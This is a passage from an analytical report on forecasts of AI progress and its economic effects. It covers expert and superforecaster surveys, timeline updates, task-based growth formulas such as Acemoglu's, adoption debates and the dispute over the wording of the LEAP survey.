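The superforecasters and experts disagreed even more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap. Experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, whereas superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes. Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and some seem to have understood the questions differently.

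Anthropic's doubled pace may be closer to threefold than it appears, because METR compared it with a period that began in March 2024, when time horizons were already growing faster than their long-run trend, while the survey used the slower years before 2024 as its baseline. The doubling still doesn't settle the question, because it is in an index score rather than effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last two years.

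### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly but began to use the speed-up AI gives programmers as evidence, alongside revenue and time horizons.

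METR's findings at Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. By their figures, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was behind that scenario.

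The reasoning is partly simple extrapolation. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but all three methods rely heavily on information from one company, so an error in that information could affect several of them at once.

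Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs of their model in which AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Yet even in the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance. The filtered forecast therefore depends on a small, unusual set of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly, might have made modelling errors and hadn't determined why the model was wrong, though they think errors are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

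Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. He gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that software alone was unlikely to sustain a runaway because research labour and compute complement each other, so additional AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which Erdil wrote with a co-author, argues that abstract reasoning is only a small part of a researcher's job, and that AI able to do the rest would need such broad abilities that it could already automate much of the economy.

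The dates 2027 and 2040 make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a superhuman AI researcher could exist well before AI has automated all work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The most similar forecast from Lifland and colleagues is a 35–65% chance that white-collar work will be automated before 2028, a year earlier. They disagree substantially about the odds, but both sides consider either outcome possible.

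Much of the remaining dispute is about how soon experiments will limit the pace of research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If Erdil is right about experimental compute, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall back as the shortage limits what its faster researchers can do. Levelling off alone wouldn't rule out the AI Futures Project's forecast, though, because its simplest extrapolation reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even if the pace rises no further.

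## From capability to adoption and economic growth

The dispute over research feedback is about how soon AI will be able to do a given piece of work. How much faster the economy then grows also depends on adoption, because an ability adds nothing to output until someone uses it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy's long-run path mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. A growth scenario therefore needs its own assumptions about adoption and economic effects, and if these are cautious, growth is slow even when capabilities advance quickly.

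Economists often begin by dividing the economy into tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint or checking an invoice. They estimate which tasks AI can do, and which of those are worth automating, since a system can cost more to set up than it saves. Then they estimate how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much it will cut their costs. They multiply the saving by these tasks' share of output to estimate the effect on the whole economy.

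### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known version in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on Hulten's theorem: a small fall in the cost of an activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the fall times the activity's share of output. If haircuts make up 1% of output and become 10% cheaper to provide, productivity rises by 0.1%. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

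gain over ten years = share of output exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the values that Acemoglu used. Tasks that AI could make significantly faster account for 19.9% of output. Only 23% of these are worth automating, a figure from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save. Where firms do use AI, labour costs fall by 27%, the average result of one experiment with professional writers and another with customer service staff. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks. So:

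0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by 0.7% in ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A worker who produces $100,000 of output a year would produce $700 more a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu's published estimate is slightly lower, at no more than 0.66%. Some tasks will be harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments, because success depends on context and is difficult to measure. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%.

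### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and replaced three of the four numbers. The table changes them one at a time.

| | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Labour's share | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 points |
| With cheaper computing | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 0.15 points |
| With wider exposure as well | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 0.46 points |
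| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 points |

The 23% figure was based on computing costs at the time of the vision study. If those costs fall by 22% a year, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years, and if they halve every year, about 80% do. The larger saving comes from including an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. The wider exposure has the largest effect and is also the most doubtful change. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that its 60% share of tasks also meant 60% of output. Combining the lowest values they found in the literature gives 0.07 points a year, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

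Economic growth from AI depends on more than how many jobs are exposed to it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts about 42% of jobs as exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of each job's activities. Yet it projects that AI will add only 1.5% to productivity and output by 2035.

*Miracle or Myth?*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates that AI will add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Their 2025 slides list adoption separately from the other inputs. In all the main scenarios, AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive. In the low scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, and it can do what language models could do in 2023. In the high scenario, 40% of firms use it, and additional software lets it help with more tasks. The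 total gain is 2.4 times as large in the high scenario as in the low one. Wider adoption contributes a factor of 1.7, and better AI contributes a factor of about 1.4.

Filippucci and colleagues' low scenario has the same 23% adoption rate as Acemoglu's estimate but more than three times as much growth. They count more tasks as exposed to AI and include the savings to firms that buy cheaper services. They also don't multiply by labour's share, because a worker who finishes sooner frees up a desk and a computer too.

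In a later OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) model three speeds of AI adoption: slow, like electricity; medium, like computers and the internet; and fast, like mobile phones. In these scenarios, between 30% and about 60% of American firms use AI intensively by 2034. Across the G7, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker with slow adoption, 0.5 to 1 with medium and 0.8 to 1.3 with fast. Part of the difference between slow and medium comes from better AI, because only the slow scenario leaves out the additional software. The medium and fast ranges overlap because Britain and the United States, which have large finance and technology sectors, can gain more from medium adoption than Japan or Italy would from fast adoption.

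All these estimates also depend on how economists convert time saved into productivity. A writer who finishes each task in 40% less time can complete 67% more tasks an hour, since 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. Earlier calculations used 40% as the gain, which is a reasonable approximation only for small savings. In the supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, Filippucci and colleagues convert the results of seven studies this way, which raises the average gain from 37% to 57%. They still assume a gain of 30%, partly because the largest gains are in programming. Even so, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, now put the possible contribution to American productivity growth at up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

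The gap is much wider when the speed-ups come from everyday use. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on how people use Anthropic's models. Both apply to 18 to 20% of wages, but the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. The resulting growth estimates are 0.06 points a year and 0.7 to 1.2 points a year, about a 16-fold difference. The size of the difference depends heavily on whether a speed-up is converted into time saved or output per hour. A tenfold speed-up saves 90% of the time, only about three times Acemoglu's 27%, but it raises output per hour by 900%. People also tend to use AI for tasks it does well, so the usage data probably overstate the gain across all work exposed to AI.

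Under the formula, one capability scenario can lead to very different growth rates. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do 60% of all work at a tenth of the labour cost. If firms use it for a quarter of that work over the following decade, the formula gives 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. If they use it for three quarters, it gives 2.3, although AI is equally capable in both cases. The figures are invented, and the example applies a theorem meant for small changes to large ones.

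### Why the formula cannot produce explosive growth

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to make the economy grow many times faster. No choice of inputs in Acemoglu's formula can produce this, because each input is a share that can't exceed 100%. If AI could do every task, every task were worth automating and AI cost nothing, the gain would be 57%, labour's whole share of costs. Spread over ten years, that is about 4.6% a year, after which there would be no labour costs left to save. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the extra growth to be temporary, ending once the whole economy has adopted AI.

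Uneven progress can reduce the gain further. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices usually fall, and unless customers buy a great deal more, it shrinks as a share of the economy. In an example from the OECD slides, the productivity of American computer and electronics makers rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, but their share of output fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Economists call this the Baumol effect. AI could shrink the share of legal or financial services in the same way, leaving growth to depend on work that is hard to automate, such as construction and care. Adding robots would help by raising productivity in more industries.

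The formula also leaves out the effect of AI on invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies heavily on computing could double productivity growth. Some evidence suggests this effect is already measurable. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is affecting official American productivity figures, and that software products and software research contributed half of the growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2024. Much of that software had nothing to do with AI, so that share is not an estimate of AI's contribution.

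### What makes growth jump

In an ordinary economy, investment runs into diminishing returns. A programmer's second computer adds less than the first, and a tenth is useless without more programmers. If AI and robots can do everything people do, a company can buy more workers in the same way it buys more computers, and returns no longer have to fall. Output then grows in proportion to the stock of machines:

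growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

If an economy reinvests 30% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually, the economy grows 10% a year (30% × 0.5 − 5%). If each dollar of machines produces only 30 cents, it grows 4%, which is fast for a rich country but not explosive. For explosive growth, the machines must therefore be productive as well as able to replace people. If AI also does research that keeps raising output per dollar of machines, growth accelerates. At one dollar of output per dollar of machines, the same formula gives 25%.

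The decisive assumption is that investment can produce a substitute for nearly all human labour. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh build their scenarios around it in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their business-as-usual scenario, there are always more complex tasks left for people, so automation never finishes and wages keep rising. In the other two, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years, respectively. Output then grows much faster, but wages collapse, possibly before automation is complete, because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. The middle scenario is therefore full automation within 20 years, which is far more radical than the OECD economists' medium-adoption scenario. Karger and colleagues cite a related model by Korinek in which productivity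 grows more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

Even if machines replace nearly all labour, the tasks left to people can limit output. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities, and people do the remaining 10%. Under the formula that Tadepalli used for research, with a σ of 0.5, total output could rise at most a hundredfold if everyone whose job disappears moves into the remaining tasks, and at most tenfold if they stop working instead. Natural resources could lower both limits.

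*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes both of these extremes for displaced workers. It also models how economic growth feeds back into AI development. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which raise effective compute. The compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many "digital workers" are available. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Acemoglu's calculation does not include this feedback.

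GATE includes some constraints that slow growth. Building chip factories and data centres quickly costs more, tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating others, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. However, the model leaves out data shortages and assumes that no new kinds of task appear. A hypothetical planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise consumption, by default with perfect knowledge of the future. Real investors don't know what the next generation of AI will be able to do, and Epoch AI expects that adding this uncertainty would make investment and automation more moderate. The model is more useful for showing how much investment could be worthwhile than for predicting what companies will spend.

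*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence while most economists don't. It adds that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. This explains much of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's, but it can't explain all of it, because the experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed still disagreed widely when asked to assume the same rapid progress.

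For a moderate scenario, the difference between automating "most" and "nearly all" labour therefore matters more than the exact time horizon. In the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario, people still set goals and limits, and robots do only some complex work outside factories. Growth could be well above Acemoglu's estimate, but the need for human work would still limit it.

### Two British economies with the same AI

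A moderate capability path can still cause severe disruption. AI is equally capable in GO-Science's scenarios "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". The table gives scores out of 5 for both, and for the slowdown scenario "Open Frontier". A high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Open Frontier |
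|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 1 | 5 |

In "Augmented Growth", legal and social limits keep people involved in most tasks, and a shortage of compute slows automation. Most firms use AI to produce more, not to cut staff. Unemployment stays stable, economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and real wages grow as they did in that decade. GO-Science thinks the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

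In "Transformation Economy", an AI system costs much less than a worker, and from 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often on lower pay, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Because people have less to spend, demand falls, which cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Two American companies supply most of the AI, so much of the profit leaves Britain.

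Faster adoption thus produces less growth in "Transformation Economy", the opposite of what the task formula predicts. The formula assumes that displaced workers find other work and that someone buys what the economy can produce. Filippucci and colleagues show that workers who leave an industry transformed by AI for a slower-growing one raise total output, because their old industry would otherwise produce more than customers want at current prices. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few dominant firms could also hold back growth by keeping new ones out, as they think happened after the internet boom.

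The scenarios differ in adoption, market concentration and international cooperation as well as displacement, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The outcomes come from expert judgement, not an economic model. But they show that a department can't infer job losses from a capability forecast. "Open Frontier" has the least capable AI in the table, yet it displaces more workers than "Augmented Growth".

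### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast its capabilities improve. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing products and using those products as separate steps. A new method can spread among researchers within weeks. Turning it into something a hospital can rely on takes much longer, since some problems appear only in real use. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even a reliable product changes little until organisations rearrange their work and laws settle who is responsible for mistakes.

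Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay before a new technology brings large economic gains. Early factories ran their machines from one central shaft, and at first owners replaced the steam engine that turned it with an electric motor and left everything else as it was. As Aghion and Bunel describe, the large gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology's invention, when each machine got its own small motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. For AI, Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which would put the gains in the next few years. The precedent implies a long wait only if the thirty years are counted from the release of ChatGPT.

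Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures on AI use. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, economist Alex Imas adds that experiments give people a suitable task and often some training, whereas in one survey only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. Imas expects companies to fix this lack of training fairly soon.

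One reply is that AI needs no new wiring or factories, because people can use it through computers they already own. The AI Futures Project wrote in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. Another reply is that adoption gets easier as AI improves. A company has to redesign its work around a tool that helps with a third of a job, but it could give a whole job to a system that was reliable enough, much as it would hire a contractor. Competition could also speed up adoption. In "Transformation Economy", new companies built around AI take business from slower ones, which then accept legal risks they had avoided.

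These replies are strongest for remote work in lightly regulated industries. A new company can replace an old software firm much more easily than it can replace a hospital or a school. AI developers face even fewer obstacles, since they can use their own systems as soon as those systems work. Using AI in AI research could therefore speed up AI progress while most of the economy still adopts AI slowly.

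### Adoption and revenue in 2026

Adoption is already broad. ITIF (2026) reports that 36.8% of people across the OECD used generative AI in 2025, with rates above 75% among students aged 16 and over but only 14% among people aged 55 to 75. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

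The low scenario in the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* had 23% of firms using AI after ten years. American businesses seem to have reached that share in about a quarter of the time, but the comparison exaggerates the speed of adoption. *Miracle or Myth?* counts regular use in a firm's core business, whereas the Census Bureau widened its question in late 2025 to cover AI in any business function.

Measures of how much people rely on AI are lower. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since their argument is about deep changes in how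 organisations work rather than how many people have tried a chatbot.

Developers' revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The number of businesses using AI grew far less than twelvefold in that time, so Anthropic's customers must be spending far more each, unless most of them came from competitors. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, but at that rate revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion is only about 0.06% of world output, though customers presumably gain more from AI than they pay for it.

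Heavy use by a minority of customers would explain both the revenue and the flat profit figures. A scenario with one adoption rate for the whole economy would not capture this uneven use, because programmers may be adopting AI as quickly as people adopted mobile phones, while hospitals adopt it as slowly as factories adopted electricity. The flat profit figures can't yet settle the dispute over slow adoption, since factories with electric motors also gained little until their owners rearranged the factories. If the replies to Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the share of companies reporting higher profits from AI should rise within a few years, first in industries that can reorganise without new buildings or a regulator's approval.

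## Asking experts how likely each scenario is

Every estimate of how much AI will add to economic growth starts from an assumption about what AI will be able to do. To choose between estimates, a planner needs to know how likely each capability scenario is. Researchers can't calculate these odds from past records, so they ask people to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in two large surveys, using the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 in both. The scenarios range from AI as an assistant to AI that rivals the best human workers.

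### Who took part

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have answered five or six forecasting questions roughly every month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited academics and staff at leading AI companies. The 339 experts who took part were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

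Karger and colleagues surveyed fewer people but asked much more of each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3%, finished the survey. After they checked qualifications, 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy researchers remained. The final sample also included 38 of the 54 superforecasters they invited and 401 of 1,395 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours, and the prizes went to the best explanations.

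With so few replies, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. About 7% of the experts on LEAP's recruitment lists joined, and under 4% of those from industry did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI developers made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, and their results barely changed. Karger and colleagues did the same for their economists, who were younger and more often European than those they had invited. Weighting can correct only for traits the researchers know about. If economists who take AI seriously are more willing to spend eight hours on a survey about it, they will still be overrepresented after weighting by age and continent.

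Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers for consistency. The three probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the overall forecast had to fit the forecasts for each scenario. For example, someone who expects at least 3% growth in every scenario can't expect 2% overall. The researchers invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them, and discarded some of the forecasts that stayed inconsistent. These changes had little effect on the group results.

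### Moderate progress as the most likely of three

The table gives each group's average answers. LEAP's question had a different wording, so its row is not strictly comparable with the others.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists (Karger and colleagues) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
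| General public (Karger and colleagues) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The moderate scenario has the highest probability in three of the four rows, but never more than half. The superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, thought slow progress slightly more likely. By these estimates, a planner who treats the moderate scenario as the expected future is more likely than not to be planning for the wrong one.

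The experts also disagreed widely around these averages. The middle half of the economists gave the moderate scenario a probability between 31.5% and 64.5%, and the middle half of the AI industry and policy experts gave slow progress between 16.5% and 60%. One LEAP member called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought it described artificial general intelligence, with a median arrival date of 2030.

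Some of this disagreement is about what the labels mean. Two LEAP members cited METR's time-horizon trend and concluded that AI would do software tasks lasting weeks or months by about 2030. One took this as a sign of moderate progress and the other as a sign of rapid progress. They expected similar AI capabilities, at least in software, but their answers count as a disagreement about the pace of progress. Robots cause a similar problem, because many respondents expected them to lag behind other kinds of AI, and each had to decide how much that lag should count.

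Both surveys also predate most of 2026. LEAP has since repeated a broader question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance in spring 2026 that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, up from 32% nine months earlier. Superforecasters raised their expectations more. If the panel answered the scenario question again, it would probably rate rapid progress as somewhat more likely.

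### The dispute over LEAP's question

LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was. The institute will ask the panel to choose in December 2030, so it can score the forecasts even if people still disagree about how far AI has come. But Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

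In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

The difference can be large, as another forum writer showed: titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, compared the answers that one set of beliefs would produce under different wordings. Suppose, in a variation on that example, that a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The panellist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then:

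0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

Because LEAP scores such answers by squared error, 34% is also the best answer to give. Under the same assumptions, someone who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and the question isn't repeated at the end. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. LEAP's 23% therefore probably mixes predicted shares with probabilities, in unknown proportions.

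The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, told titotal that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects other experts to conclude, and lets researchers reward accuracy. He added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. This is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't settle what the 23% means.

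In the later survey, which offers a partial check, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that an expert panel would judge each scenario the best match. Their superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, close to the 14% from LEAP's superforecasters. This suggests that most superforecasters had treated LEAP's question as one about probability. By spring 2026, LEAP had used a clearer wording for a question about artificial general intelligence, asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Answers to this question are probabilities and can still be scored.

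Bouchard's other main objection, which applies to both surveys because they use the same scenarios, is that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and Bouchard worried that the options offered would push everyone's estimates upwards.

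One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and that some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author is right that "slow" was logically the best match for anything slower, but the missing option may still have changed people's answers. The institute could test this by giving some respondents a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

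### What detailed scenarios do to judgement

Research on probability judgements gives some reason to expect that adding a fourth scenario would change the experts' answers. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. People give a possibility more weight when someone spells out what it includes. "Slow progress" includes a complete stall, a long plateau and a collapse in investment, but the surveys describe none of these. Listing them separately would probably raise the total probability given to slow progress and lower the total for the other two scenarios.

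Philip Tetlock, who later co-wrote both AI surveys, found that imagining scenarios in detail can distort even experts' probabilities. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each outcome might come about, they judged more of the outcomes likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas. They were usually better forecasters, but they could also think of more ways for each scenario to come true.

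The AI surveys limit this effect by making the three probabilities add up to 100%, so vivid detail can't inflate all of them at once. The detail can still mislead people who read the results. A scenario can be the best match without most of its details coming true, but the institute's first announcement described a 23% chance of a world in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops cancer cures. Even if "rapid" did have a 23% chance of being the best match, and each of these feats then had an independent 80% chance, the probability of all four would be only 9%. The feats would tend to arrive together, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 23%. Treating the full set of details as equally likely is the error that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters' judgements about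 Poland.

### Growth under each scenario

Respondents in the later survey forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario in turn had happened. The table shows their median forecasts of annual US economic growth.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
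| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario lie between the overall and rapid figures, and simple arithmetic narrows the range for economists. They expect 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, to which they give a weight of 14%. Growth across the other two scenarios must then average:

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 = 2.4%

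If annual growth in the moderate scenario is at least the overall 2.5%, growth in the slow scenario can be no more than about 2.2%. If it is 2.7% in the moderate scenario, it would be 2.0% in the slow one, which is about what most official and private forecasters expect. The economists' answers therefore imply that moderate rather than slow AI progress would add roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth before 2030.

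This is only approximate because the growth figures are medians and the 14% is an average. Suppose three forecasters all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Two of them give rapid progress a 10% chance, and one expects 3% growth if it happens while the other expects 4%. The third gives it a 40% chance and expects 6%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1%, 2.2% and 3.6%, with a median of 2.2%. The median for the rapid scenario is 4% and its average weight is 20%. The same arithmetic gives 1.75% for growth without rapid progress, although all three expect 2%.

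The short-term figures also understate what economists think AI could do. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends a year earlier, before most firms could have used such systems. Even for 2045–2049, the median forecast is only 3.5% growth a year if AI progress is rapid. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. But when Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges, they found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year in that period.

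Economists expect a larger effect on work. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expect this share to fall to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and to 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to the difference, but warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. Conditional forecasts include those other differences, so AI need not have caused the whole gap.

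### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Asking for both kinds of forecast also shows where a disagreement comes from. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 8% after rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts, 4.4% and 2.6%, differ only because they disagree about AI's pace. Two others might agree on a 14% chance of rapid progress but disagree about its effects, with one expecting it to bring growth of 3% and the other 10%.

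Karger and colleagues split the variation in all the experts' forecasts in this way and found that the experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress. In 2025, Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle less of the economic dispute than many people assume.

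The scenarios may exaggerate this result, though. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that narrowly beats the best human workers and AI that far exceeds them. Two economists who both assume rapid progress can therefore have very different levels of AI capability in mind. The resulting gap between their growth forecasts would count as a disagreement about effects, even if it came from different views of how far AI will advance.

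### Conditional forecasts of major harm

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the scenarios in LEAP's ninth round to ask experts about major risks from AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares the median expert forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios. It defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
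|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
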